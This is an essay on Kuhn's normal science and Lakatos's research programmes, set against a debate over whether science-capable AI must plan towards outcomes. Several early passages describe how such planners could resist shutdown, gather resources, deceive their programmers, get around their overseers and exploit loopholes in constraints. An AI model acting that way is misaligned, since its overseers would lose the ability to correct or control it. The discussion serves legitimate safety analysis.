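# Normal science, paradigm change and whether AI research needs outcome-directed planning

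## What are normal science, paradigm change and outcome-directed planning?

Normal science is research that takes a scientific community's framework for granted and extends or sharpens it. A paradigm change replaces that framework with another. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, drew the distinction in 1962 to describe how fields such as astronomy, physics and chemistry develop. The distinction now bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers argue that an AI system able to do important science would have to plan towards outcomes in the world, and that such planning brings dangerous aims, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. One reply is that most science is bounded puzzle-solving, which looks more like a computer's search through possibilities than an attempt to change the world.

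### The dispute

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that planning is necessary for AI systems that could dramatically speed up work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Nobody can give such a system step-by-step instructions. You can tell a cook every step in making a cake, or you can ask for a cake and leave the steps to the cook. With cancer, you can only ask for a cure, because nobody knows the steps.

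The obstacles are also hard to foresee. For example, a supplier's steel may fail its tests, or the only method that would work may not exist yet. A developer could in principle store a response to every obstacle in advance, but that would take a huge amount of computation, and the stored responses would fail on any class of obstacle the developer had not imagined. It takes less computation for the system to work out a route to the desired outcome when it meets an obstacle. Barnett and Gillen therefore conclude that a system that succeeds at this kind of work will behave roughly as if it were choosing actions to reach outcomes. This is dangerous if training has led the system to pursue a different outcome from the one its developers intended, since a system that good at getting around obstacles could probably get around its overseers.

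They accept that some useful AI can be safe, such as a system that writes fairly simple code. Their argument therefore depends on what science demands. Their examples of hard science include both the Apollo Program and the development of quantum mechanics, and it is not obvious that these needed the same kind of thinking. Engineers reached the Moon with Newton's mechanics, whereas physicists developed quantum mechanics because Newton's failed for atoms.

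The reply from puzzle-solving is that AI could perhaps do a large share of science without planning towards anything beyond the puzzle. Most scientists spend most of their time on normal science, such as measuring a known constant more precisely or fitting an accepted model to one more orbit. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025), following Kuhn, describes normal science as problem solving within a predefined conceptual space, and computers already search predefined spaces well. The record so far also offers some support. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) finds AI most effective inside research programmes that people design and direct, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls AI scientists valuable for normal science but so far limited in conceptual leaps.

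Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, two AI researchers, argued over much the same point in 2021. It came up again in the online discussion of Barnett and Gillen's report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, where one reader suggested that an AI could design a fusion rocket from general principles, without tuning the design to an exact effect in the world, and that such an AI would probably not be dangerous. The person who replied agreed that the danger comes from aiming at real-world effects, but doubted that anyone could keep a science-capable AI inside a narrow domain, the way a chess program stays inside chess, because science is usually a task in the real world.

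### Kuhn and Lakatos

Kuhn (1922–1996) trained as a physicist and turned to history. Aristotle's physics bewildered him until he stopped reading it as a failed attempt at Newton's. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he called the framework that a scientific community shares a paradigm: its theory, model solutions, methods and standards. Within a paradigm scientists solve puzzles, which Kuhn took to be problems with an assured solution. Anomalies are results that go against what the paradigm led scientists to expect and that resist explanation. When anomalies shake confidence in the paradigm badly enough, a crisis follows, which may end in a new paradigm. K. Brad Wray, in *Thomas Kuhn The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, gives the example of Descartes's physics, in which bodies move only when something touches them, and Newton's, in which gravity acts at a distance.

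According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn thought that scientists in normal periods work on puzzles without testing their guiding theories or trying to confirm them. He held that this commitment to their theories lets them make progress. Kuhn was arguing against two other views of science. One is the popular view that science grows by adding new truths to old ones. The other is the philosopher Karl Popper's view that good scientists keep trying to refute their most important theories, and that one reproducible contrary result is enough to reject a theory.

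Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who admired Popper, set out his alternative in a 1970 essay. He analysed science in terms of research programmes. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions, which its followers agree not to give up, and a partly worked-out plan for which models to build next. Lakatos rejected the idea that a single contrary result should refute a theory. He also rejected Kuhn's account of paradigm change, which he thought left scientists without rational grounds for switching. The plan is the part most relevant to the dispute about AI, because if ordinary research follows a plan laid down years ahead, the term "puzzle-solving" may understate how much foresight it takes.

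### Search problems

A search problem has a starting point, a set of permitted steps and a test for a solution. In one example, you have a three-litre jug, a five-litre jug and a tap. Both jugs start empty. You may fill a jug, empty it, or pour it into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The test is whether either jug holds exactly four litres.

There are six possible moves at each turn, counting the ones that do nothing, and the shortest solution takes six moves. A solver that tried every sequence of that length would try 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 46,656 sequences. With *b* moves available at each turn and a solution *d* moves deep, there are *b* to the power *d* sequences to try, so blind search becomes impractical on problems not much bigger than this one.

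Solvers get round this with heuristics, rules of thumb about which steps look promising. One for the jugs is to work back from the target. Four litres is a full large jug less one, so you need to pour exactly one litre into the small jug, which must already hold two. Two litres remain in the large jug after you fill it and pour off three. The six moves follow without trial and error.

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, listed the characteristics of a well-structured problem. They include a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, a mechanical way of applying it, and a space in which the solver can represent both the starting state and the goal. The jug problem easily has these characteristics. But Simon treated them as matters of degree and relative to the solver's power, so a problem may be well structured for one solver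 and not for another. In the abstract, he calls the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems vague and fluid. This makes it hard to sort research tasks permanently into safe searches and everything else.

### Outcome-directed planning

Outcome-directed planning means choosing actions because of the results the planner predicts they will have. Writers on AI safety often call it consequentialist planning, which is distinct from the ethical theory of consequentialism. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of going to the airport because you want to be in Oxford later, not because you like airports. To plan this way, you need to be able to predict what will happen if you go and if you stay, prefer one result to the other, and act on that preference.

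Because forecasts are uncertain, a planner needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. For example, a traveller choosing between a slow train and a flight they might miss has to know how much worse missing the flight would be than taking the train. The planner therefore needs a number for each outcome, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest sum of probability × utility over all the outcomes.

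Barnett and Gillen offer a formal test of whether a goal is about outcomes. Let *a* stand for the early actions, *s* for the later state of the world and *g* for whether the goal was achieved. The goal is outcome-directed if

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells an observer about another, and ε is a small number. Once you know that the traveller is in Oxford, finding out how she got there tells you almost nothing more about whether she succeeded.

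By this standard, search and planning overlap. The jug heuristic already works from a desired end to the means, and Arbital counts a chess program that looks far ahead as outcome-directed over a narrow domain. The program's forecasts cover less of the world than the traveller's, because it predicts only positions on a board. A person can see that a good move wins a game, that enough wins take a tournament, that the prize money rents a car and that the car can be used to fetch milk from the supermarket. Plans also differ in their horizon, which is how far ahead they reach in time or steps.

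Some systems reach outcomes without forecasting anything. A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may only repeat the moves that won before, with no model of what the ball will do. From the outside, it looks like a planner until conditions change. Evolution also works without forecasting. It produced bodies that reproduced well in the past, and it did not adjust when people started using birth control.

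### Why different planners may want the same means

An instrumental goal is something that a planner pursues because it helps with many other goals. Suppose that one system plans to cure malaria, another to win chess tournaments and a third to make as many paperclips as possible. Each forecasts that being switched off tomorrow would mean fewer cures, trophies or paperclips, so all three rank staying on above being off, even though none values staying on for its own sake. The same reasoning favours more money and computing power. Arbital lists resisting shutdown, building further agents and deceiving the programmers among the strategies that arise by default from such reasoning. The argument requires the planner to understand the relevant part of the world. An ordinary chess program has no power switch in its model of the board, so it has no reason to guard one. The time horizon matters too,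 since a planner whose task ends within the minute gains little from being on tomorrow.

### Four questions inside the word "bounded"

The claim that most science is bounded can mean at least four things. A crossword is bounded in all four senses. A ten-year project to build a scientific instrument may be normal science from beginning to end, yet it is unbounded in at least one of them.

| Question | A crossword | A ten-year instrument project |
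|---|---|---|
| Is the framework fixed? | Yes: the language and the rules of the game | Yes: accepted physics |
| Is success specified? | Yes: each answer fits its clue and the crossing letters | Partly: there is a target for sensitivity, but what counts as a good design changes on the way |
| How long is the horizon? | An hour | Ten years |
| Are the means limited? | Yes: letters in squares | Barely: budgets, suppliers, hiring, permits |

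Later sections put these four questions to each kind of research, because the answers need not go together.

A fixed framework and limited means, for instance, do not always occur together. Wray notes that in a crisis scientists may turn to thought experiments, as Galileo and Einstein did. A thought experiment can put a basic concept in doubt with only pen and paper. The framework can also change during a project. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026) sorts collaboration between people and AI into puzzle-solving, evaluating anomalies and exploring new paradigms, and warns that real work does not stay in one mode.

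*Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) calls some problems "easy", meaning that success can be clearly specified. To predict the shape of a protein, for example, a scientist specifies the input (the sequence of amino acids), the output (a three-dimensional structure) and a measure of error (the average distance of each amino acid from its true place). The engineering may still be formidable, and a clear test of success does not rule out the need for outcome-directed planning. Barnett and Gillen's model of a task that demands such planning is curing cancer, which also has a clear test, since a treatment succeeds if it removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

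A task can have a long horizon but allow only a narrow range of means. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem with an exact test in which every step had to be a valid inference. Barnett and Gillen count that proof among their hard tasks, alongside the Manhattan Project, which required much broader means, including building a city in the desert. Horizon also matters to a different reply to the pessimists. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which answers a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, argues that developers need not build AI with long-term outcome-directed motivations that people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard.

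Barnett and Gillen call limits on an agent's means "constraints". Whether an agent has kept to a constraint depends almost entirely on what it did, rather than on how things turned out later. In chess, the constraints are rules that list every legal move, and the outcome is checkmate. No such list exists for an instrument project. A manager could forbid false statements to the funding agency, but the rule would still allow selective disclosure and misleading definitions that are technically correct. Barnett and Gillen expect that a system searching creatively for ways to reach its goal will eventually find such loopholes. They think rules without them are hard, but not impossible, to write.

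## What makes a research problem a puzzle?

An everyday puzzle, such as a jigsaw or a crossword, tests the solver's skill. Kuhn (1962) argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that the problems of normal science share two features with such puzzles: the people working on them are sure that a solution exists, and rules limit both what counts as a solution and the steps they may take to reach it. This description also seems to fit the problem of the two jugs. Whether normal science is really a kind of search depends on how closely actual research fits the description.

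### The work that a new paradigm leaves

Kuhn thought that a scientific paradigm was more like a judge's decision in common law, which later courts have to interpret for cases the judge never considered, than like a paradigm in grammar. A pupil who knows *amo, amas, amat* can conjugate hundreds of other Latin verbs by copying the pattern. A scientific paradigm starts with a few impressive successes and a promise of more. Newton's *Principia* explained the orbits of the planets, some irregularities in the moon's motion and some scattered results on pendulums and tides, but Newton worked out few other applications. Kuhn called the remaining work mopping up, and thought that it occupies most scientists for their whole careers.

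Kuhn divided this work into three overlapping classes. In the first, scientists determine facts that the paradigm has shown to be important, such as the positions of stars, the wavelengths of light or the boiling points of liquids. One of his examples is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who owed his reputation to the precision and range of his methods for measuring familiar kinds of things, not to the novelty of what he found.

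The second class is matching facts with theory. This is harder than it sounds, because a mathematical theory often makes contact with measurement in very few places. Kuhn counted no more than three for Einstein's general relativity when he wrote. Newton's second law, *f = ma*, got its first unequivocal demonstration almost a century after the *Principia*, from a device called Atwood's machine. Two nearly equal weights hang from a cord over a pulley, and the heavier one sinks slowly. If the masses are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and you ignore friction and the pulley's own mass, the law predicts an acceleration of

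*a* = *g*(*m*₁ − *m*₂)/(*m*₁ + *m*₂)

where *g* is the acceleration of free fall. With weights of 51 and 49 grams, *a* is 2% of *g*, so the heavier weight takes about 3.2 seconds to sink a metre, against 0.45 seconds if you dropped it. As Kuhn pointed out, nobody without Newton's theory would have had any use for the readings.

Kuhn thought the third class, articulating the theory, was the most important. It includes measuring constants whose values the theory doesn't specify. Newton could solve his problems without knowing how strongly two given masses attract each other, and nobody built an apparatus that could measure this until Henry Cavendish did in the 1790s. The class also includes finding quantitative laws. Physicists who measured electrical attraction with ordinary pan balances found no simple regularity. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb already thought of electricity as a fluid whose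 particles act on each other at a distance, so he built a device to measure the force between point charges and found that it falls with the square of the distance.

Some articulation looks more like exploration. In the caloric theory, heat was a fluid. Physicists agreed on how to apply the theory to mixing hot and cold bodies, but not on why a gas heats up when compressed. Empty space might hold heat, or a gas's capacity for heat might change with pressure. They ran many experiments to choose between these explanations, without doubting that heat was a fluid.

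Theoretical work falls into much the same classes, and it can be extremely difficult. Newton had ignored the planets' pull on each other when he derived their orbits. Euler, Lagrange, Laplace and Gauss did some of their most brilliant work on problems of this sort, improving the match between Newton's theory and astronomical observations. Calling a problem a puzzle therefore doesn't indicate how hard it is.

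### What "assured" means

If you drew pieces at random from two jigsaws, probably nobody could fit them together, so failing would be little evidence of a lack of skill. Kuhn therefore did not consider this a puzzle. He thought the most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles either, largely because they may have no solution.

Curing cancer is one of Barnett and Gillen's main examples, so this remark makes it harder to answer them by pointing to puzzle-solving. The problem has a clear test of success, but that does not guarantee that anything will pass it. Parts of the problem may still be puzzles. Biochemists can reasonably expect to find out how tightly a given drug binds to a given protein, for instance, but they have no similar reason to expect that such answers will add up to a cure. Kuhn also warned that a paradigm can cut a community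 off from socially important problems, because its members cannot state them in terms of the concepts and instruments they have.

With the jugs, you could list every sequence of six moves and prove that one of them works. Scientists have no such proof that a problem about nature has a solution. Kuhn claimed that a paradigm gives a community a way to choose problems it can assume are solvable, as long as it takes the paradigm for granted. In *Normal Science*, Thomas Nickles (2002) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this claim. The weak version is only that scientists pick problems that suit their methods. In the strong version, a mature field already has a solved example for every major type of problem it expects to meet, and its members expect each new solution to combine some of these examples. Earlier work also gives them an idea of what the answer will look like.

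Even the strong version can be wrong about a particular problem. Nickles gives the example of the nature of gravity, which Newtonian physicists first regarded as a genuine problem. They failed to solve it for so long that they set it aside, without much immediate damage to the paradigm.

Karl Popper accused Kuhn's normal scientist of being a victim of indoctrination. Schindler's *Normal Science* argues that scientists have good grounds for their commitment to a paradigm as long as it has a strong record and there is no better alternative. They also know that every paradigm has shortcomings, and if they dropped each one at the first sign of trouble, they would never find out how much it could explain. On Schindler's account, the assurance is a well-supported bet, which fits the case of gravity better than "guarantee" does.

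### Why failure counts against the scientist

If everyone assumes that a solution exists, someone who fails to find it has probably not been clever or careful enough. Kuhn wrote that when a project gives an unexpected result, the failure usually "reflects not on nature but on the scientist". The pan-balance measurements of electrical attraction, for example, gave no consistent result, and physicists paid them little attention.

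Some made-up numbers show why this is reasonable. Suppose that a community is 95% confident that a problem has a solution, and that a competent attempt on a solvable problem succeeds one time in five. After one failure, the probability that there is no solution is

0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06

so the community has hardly any more reason to doubt the paradigm than before. After ten independent failures, the figure is about one in three. A single failure is weak evidence against the paradigm, but repeated failures by able people are not, and Kuhn's account of anomalies begins from cases like these.

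In the eighteenth century, physicists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some suggested changing the law of gravity at short distances, which in Kuhn's view would have replaced the puzzle with a different one. Most kept the law, and in 1750, about sixty years after the *Principia*, one of them applied it successfully by correcting a fault in the mathematics.

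Scientists still reject ideas during periods of normal science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn accepted that an experiment could refute a speculative solution to a puzzle. Such an experiment does not refute the theory that the scientist used to set the puzzle.

### Rules on what counts as a solution

To solve a jigsaw, you have to use all the pieces, turn their plain sides down and join them without forcing. A child who ignores these rules could still arrange the pieces into an attractive picture, but wouldn't have solved the jigsaw. Normal science has similar restrictions. Someone who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light has to show, from accepted optical theory, that the numbers it gives for each colour are the quantities the theory calls wavelengths. If she can't, her colleagues may conclude that she has measured nothing.

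Some of these rules are explicit laws, such as Newton's. Others are commitments to certain instruments and ways of using them, or broad beliefs about what the world contains. After about 1630, for example, most physical scientists assumed that everything consists of tiny particles and that a good explanation must refer to their shapes, sizes and motions. The chemist Robert Boyle gave special attention to reactions that he could interpret as one substance turning into another, since these seemed to show particles rearranging.

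The rules of a research puzzle are harder to write down than those of chess, which fit on a page. Kuhn admitted that he was stretching the word "rule" to cover things like an "established viewpoint". When he tried to write down the rules that a particular group of scientists shared, he found that some of them would probably have rejected any wording he chose. They agreed about which achievements were successes but often disagreed about why.

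### Learning from examples

Kuhn decided that scientists in a field mainly share a stock of solved problems, which he called exemplars in his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Scientists learn from exemplars, such as the pendulum or the ball on a slope, and use them as models for new problems. Exemplars also give them further puzzles, ways to approach those puzzles, and a standard for judging the answers.

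Kuhn's evidence came partly from teaching. Physics students often say that they have read a chapter and understood it perfectly, yet they cannot do the problems at the end. They know that *f = ma*, but the formula is only a sketch of an equation. For an object in free fall it becomes

*mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*²

where *s* is the distance fallen and *t* the time. For a pendulum of length *l*, at an angle θ from the vertical, it becomes

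*mg* sin θ = −*ml* d²θ/d*t*²

You cannot get the second equation from the first by algebra. The student has to recognise which part of the weight pulls the bob along its arc, after which only the calculation is left. She usually recognises it by noticing that the problem is like one she has already done.

Researchers do the same thing at a higher level. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its original height on a second slope of any angle, and he learned to see this as similar to a pendulum's swing. To analyse a pendulum with an extended bob, Christiaan Huygens imagined the bob as many point-sized pendulums tied together, then imagined releasing the ties in mid-swing. Each point would rise separately, but their common centre of gravity could rise only to its starting height.

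In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli applied the same idea to water running out of a hole in a tank. Say that the hole is a depth *h* below the surface. When a little water leaves, the effect on the centre of gravity is as if that amount had dropped from the surface to the hole, through the height *h*. Water leaving at speed *v* could, if you turned it upwards, rise to a height of *v*²/2*g*. In a wide tank the remaining water barely moves, so the two heights must be equal:

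*v*²/2*g* = *h*, so *v* = √(2*gh*)

At a depth of one metre, this speed is about 4.4 metres per second. All three men used the same principle, that a body can rise as far as it has fallen. Kuhn argues that the principle was almost useless until someone saw what counted as the fall and the rise in each problem.

### Ducks, geese and swans

Kuhn's *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* uses the example of a small boy, Johnny, to show how someone can see a likeness without a rule that defines it. Johnny is walking through a zoo with his father, who points out a swan. Johnny then calls another bird a swan, and his father tells him it is a goose. Johnny gets the next swan right, but then calls a duck a goose. After a few more corrections, he can identify the birds as well as his father can, although he may be unable to define a swan.

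Kuhn suggests that the walk has changed how Johnny sees. Features such as the length and curve of the neck now stand out, and others have faded, so that birds of one kind look alike and there is a gap between the kinds. A philosopher could try to replace this skill with rules by drawing a boundary around each group. If he draws it tightly around the birds Johnny has met, the next swan may fall outside. If he draws it so widely that the groups touch, Johnny loses his knowledge that there are no birds halfway between swans and geese. A boundary in between works for a time, but the philosopher may have to redraw it whenever a new bird turns up.

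Ohm's law, that current equals voltage divided by resistance, shows why this matters in the laboratory. You could write the rule physicists use to identify resistance as voltage divided by current, or as the reading from a measuring circuit called a Wheatstone bridge. Both rules may fit everything physicists have done so far. Suppose someone then applies a higher voltage than anyone has tried before, and the ratio of voltage to current changes. If resistance is the bridge reading, she has found an exception to Ohm's law. If resistance is voltage divided by current, the law can have no exceptions, so she has found that resistance varies with voltage. Her colleagues would do different experiments depending on which rule they followed.

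Nickles reads all this as case-based reasoning, which in AI refers to programs that store solved cases, look up the ones closest to a new problem and adapt their solutions. He thinks later work in cognitive psychology has supported Kuhn's break with older theories of thought as rule-following. *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?* (Bird, 2012) lists several other philosophers who have used research on case-based and analogical thinking to develop Kuhn's ideas. But Nickles finds Kuhn's account too neat, because Kuhn treated training and research as essentially the same activity. They differ at least in that a student can guess from the chapter which solved problem to copy, while a researcher has to find the right one among everything she knows.

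Relying on a sense of likeness may also seem to leave no room for argument. Schindler discusses an earlier book in which Bird objected that Kuhn needed to say more about where reasoning comes in. Kuhn can at least partly answer this, because the likeness only suggests an equation. The scientist still has to work out its consequences and compare them with experiment.

Kuhn did not think this skill was mysterious or unique to people, and he was writing a computer program to imitate it. The program turned each input, a string of digits, into a point in a space where nearby points counted as similar. Given the correct grouping of the inputs, it could adjust the conversion until the groups separated. Programs that learn from labelled examples now do this routinely, so the lack of explicit rules is a poor reason to think a machine could not do normal science.

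### Where the comparison with search holds

Much of normal science comes close to what Simon called a well-structured problem. In a wavelength measurement, Kuhn said, scientists know almost everything about the result in advance, but "the way to achieve that outcome remains very much in doubt". In the jug puzzle, likewise, you know that you want four litres and have to find the moves. The puzzle of the moon also fits. Physicists had the law, the rules of mathematics and the moon's observed positions, which their calculation had to match. Nickles describes normal problem-solving as a search of the unknown, though "a very bounded one".

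The comparison is weaker for the step that Kuhn cared about most, seeing a likeness between a new problem and a solved one. The jug puzzle comes with a description of the jugs and the permitted moves, whereas Bernoulli had to find the description of his problem himself, and the answer then followed in a line. The "easy" problems of *Artificial intelligence for science* also begin only after someone has found such a description. But seeing a likeness is not outcome-directed planning either. Johnny can call a bird a swan without predicting what will happen if he does. A system could be very good at this step, and so at an important part of science, without forecasting the effects of its actions on the world.

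When scientists choose a puzzle, their training makes a few problems stand out, so they do not have to go through every possible problem and reject most of them. Nickles says that the most doable problems are those that resemble solved ones, and a sense of likeness may be enough to recognize these. But scientists also want problems that will lead to further work. Nickles asks which few of the hundreds of papers in recent volumes of *The Physical Review* will matter for the future of physics. Rouse (2002) likewise argues that researchers care less about whether their present beliefs are likely to be true than about whether those beliefs can guide further research. A scientist who chooses on this basis has to predict what other people will be able to do with her result, so she is planning towards an outcome, even if that outcome is only a change in what her field knows.

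Building apparatus fits the description of a puzzle least well. Coulomb used electrical theory to decide what his device had to measure, but the theory could not list the permitted steps for building it. Someone building a spectrometer has to deal with vibration, stray light and late deliveries, and chooses each remedy for its expected effect. As Rouse notes, scientists often change a procedure or an instrument to get past a difficulty they have not fully explained. This is outcome-directed planning, even when it is confined to one laboratory bench. Kuhn's examples of apparatus for normal research also include radio telescopes and synchrotrons, which are large particle accelerators, and he remarked that such equipment had required "first-rate talent, much time, and considerable financial backing".

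## Can a research programme be planned in advance?

In Kuhn's account, scientists choose most of their puzzles because they resemble ones already solved. Lakatos credited scientists with more foresight. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he argued that theorists with a strong programme largely decide the order of their problems in advance, at their desks, and pay little attention to contrary observations along the way. A longer version of the argument, from 1970, appears in the posthumous collection *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978).

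### The hard core and the protective belt

Newton's laws alone do not tell an astronomer where to find Mars tonight. She also needs the positions and masses of the other planets, and a theory of how air bends light on its way to her telescope. Let *C* stand for the laws, *B* for everything else she relies on, and *O* for the observation she predicts. If she looks and *O* is false, her reasoning runs:

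*C* and *B* together imply *O*; *O* is false; so *C* and *B* are not both true.

Logic alone does not determine which of the two she should give up. Lakatos called *C* the hard core of a research programme and *B* its protective belt. The negative heuristic is the rule that followers of the programme must always blame something in the belt. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation.

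Lakatos used to illustrate this in lectures with an imaginary planet that strays slightly from its predicted path. A Newtonian suggests that a small unseen planet is pulling it, calculates where this planet must be, and asks for a bigger telescope. If the telescope shows nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he questions the theory behind its instruments, still without questioning the law of gravitation.

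Lakatos allowed such revisions, which could look like a way of never admitting a mistake, only if each one predicted something that the previous version did not. The dust cloud meets this condition because it could be detected by satellite at a calculated position, whereas saying that Newton's laws hold for every planet except this one would predict nothing new.

### Newton's sequence of models

Scientists use the positive heuristic to decide what to do next, since the negative heuristic covers only what to leave alone. Lakatos described the positive heuristic as a "partially articulated set of suggestions or hints" for developing the belt. It usually takes the form of a series of models, each more complicated and realistic than the last. His main example, in both the 1968 paper and the 1970 essay, is Newton's work on the planets.

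Newton began with one planet, treated as a point, going round a sun that was also a point and could not move. From this model he worked out that an elliptical orbit of the kind Kepler had described needs a force that falls with the square of the distance. The mathematics is easier for a circle. A planet that takes a time *T* to go round a circle of radius *r* accelerates towards the centre at 4π²*r*/*T*². Kepler had found that *T*² is proportional to *r*³, so for some constant *k*

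acceleration = 4π²*r*/(*kr*³) = 4π²/(*kr*²)

and a planet twice as far out feels a quarter of the pull.

Newton's third law rules out this model. If the sun pulls the planet, the planet pulls the sun equally hard, so the sun cannot stay still. In the second model, both bodies therefore go round their common centre of gravity. The correction is small. The sun has about 1,047 times the mass of Jupiter, which is 778 million kilometres away, so the centre of gravity of the pair is about 743,000 kilometres from the centre of the sun, just outside its surface. Lakatos pointed out that Newton needed no observation to see that he had to make this change.

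The second model still had only one planet, although astronomers knew of six. The third had several, each attracted by the sun but not by the others. Newton knew this was also false, since the same law of gravitation applies to any two bodies. He left out the forces between planets because they make the mathematics much harder.

All these bodies were still points, and a point with mass would have infinite density, so in the fourth model Newton replaced the points with balls. He now had to add up the pulls of all the parts of a ball. He eventually proved that a uniform ball attracts anything outside it as if all its mass were at its centre, so the earlier results still held. Real planets also spin, so he next modelled spinning balls and their wobbles.

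In Lakatos's telling, Newton added the forces between planets only then. When Jupiter and Saturn are closest, Jupiter pulls Saturn with about half a per cent of the sun's force, which is not negligible. Lakatos says that at this point Newton "started to look more anxiously at the facts". The model explained many of them but failed on others, and Newton then worked on planets that bulge at the equator.

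Lakatos concluded that most of these puzzles were foreseeable from the first model, and that Newton must have known his early versions were false. A scientist expects to replace a model, in this sense, and knows roughly what will replace it. An astronomer who showed that the planets deviate from the first model's predictions would have told Newton nothing new.

### Bohr's programme

Experiments had suggested that electrons orbit a small nucleus, but according to the accepted theory of electromagnetism, an orbiting electron should radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus. In 1913 Niels Bohr assumed that electrons have certain permitted orbits and radiate only when they jump from one to another. This assumption was part of the hard core of his research programme, even though it contradicted the accepted theory.

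Lakatos gives him a plan much like Newton's. Bohr would start with hydrogen, which has one electron, in a circular orbit round a fixed nucleus. Elliptical orbits would follow, then a nucleus that could move, and eventually complicated atoms and molecules. The first model already predicted the wavelengths λ of the light that hydrogen gives out. For the visible lines,

1/λ = *R*(1/2² − 1/*m*²)

where *R* is a constant and *m* is 3, 4, 5 and so on.

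There was an awkward exception. In 1896 the astronomer Edward Pickering had found lines in the light of a star that seemed to belong to hydrogen, but the model had no place for them. Alfred Fowler later produced such lines in a tube of hydrogen and helium. Bohr answered that they came from helium that had lost one of its two electrons. The nucleus then has twice the charge of hydrogen's, which multiplies *R* by four, and one series of its lines is

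1/λ = 4*R*(1/4² − 1/*k*²) = *R*(1/2² − 1/(*k*/2)²)

The lines fall where hydrogen's do when *k* is even and in between when *k* is odd, so astronomers had understandably taken them for hydrogen. Bohr correctly predicted that the lines would also appear in a tube of helium and chlorine with no hydrogen.

Fowler then noticed that the wavelengths were slightly wrong. Bohr replied that he had calculated with a fixed nucleus, but that the nucleus and the electron both move around their common centre of gravity. Newton had made the same correction in his second model. A helium nucleus is about four times as heavy as a hydrogen nucleus and moves less, so the ratio between the two constants should be about 4.0016 instead of 4. Fowler accepted this. Lakatos thought that Bohr would have reached the corrected model even if nobody had measured anything.

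The plan did not cover everything. When Arnold Sommerfeld worked out the elliptical orbits in 1915, he unexpectedly found that they added no new energy levels. He got new levels only when he included Einstein's relativity, which matters because the electrons move fast enough for their mass to change. The models also predicted some spectral lines that never appeared, and Wolfgang Pauli later explained their absence with a new principle that limits which states electrons can share. Lakatos called an addition like Pauli's, which nobody had in mind in 1913, a creative shift in the positive heuristic.

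### When scientists may ignore an anomaly

If the scientist already knows what is wrong with her model, she has little reason to stop for each result that disagrees with it. Her next planned correction will remove some of the disagreements, but she cannot yet tell which. Lakatos therefore thought it reasonable to list the anomalies and set them aside, in the hope that later versions would explain them. He expected scientists to become preoccupied with anomalies only when the positive heuristic was running out of ideas, and he suggested that they may experience this as what Kuhn called a "crisis".

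The chemist William Prout is his most extreme case of patience. In 1815 Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number of hydrogen weights. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious problem. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and set about improving the methods of purification. One leading chemist, Jean Stas, gave up in 1860 and declared the idea baseless, but others carried on. In the twentieth century, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom that behave alike in chemical reactions. About three-quarters have a weight close to 35 and the rest close to 37, so the average is

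0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5

Prout's followers were right to doubt that their samples were pure. But no chemical method could have separated the two kinds, and Lakatos notes that the solution came from a distant research programme on atomic structure. Their plan kept them working on a good question for a century, but it did not lead them to the answer.

This patience needs a limit, or defenders of any failed theory could ask for it. Lakatos calls a programme progressive if each new version predicts new facts and experiments at least occasionally confirm some of these predictions. He calls it degenerating if its followers only explain facts after others have found them, or if its new predictions come from a series of patches that do not follow from its positive heuristic. By this standard, having a plan and keeping to it is part of what makes a programme good.

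Bohr's programme went through both phases. In its last years, its formula for the light given out by certain molecules failed. His followers replaced a term *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1), which fitted the measurements, but nothing in the programme explained why. Wave mechanics, which began with Louis de Broglie's work in 1924, explained this change and others like it, and soon replaced Bohr's programme. Lakatos thought that scientists have an objective reason to drop a programme only when a rival, like wave mechanics, explains what the old programme explained and predicts more.

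### How far the history fits

Lakatos called his histories "rational reconstructions" and used footnotes to say where real scientists had behaved differently. In his main text, for example, Bohr plans from the start to allow for the electron's spin, but Lakatos notes in a footnote that Bohr accepted the idea only in 1926. The main text also has Prout patiently setting anomalies aside. In another footnote, Lakatos says that Prout denied there were any and insisted that the weight of chlorine was exactly 36. Kuhn objected that no historian would include in his narrative a report he knew to be false.

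Lakatos replied, in effect, that spin fits naturally into the outline of Bohr's programme, and that historians can sometimes see what a programme contains only with hindsight. This may be a fair way to judge a theory, but it is poor evidence that anyone planned the work, because a historian who adds later discoveries to the original plan will find that the plan included them.

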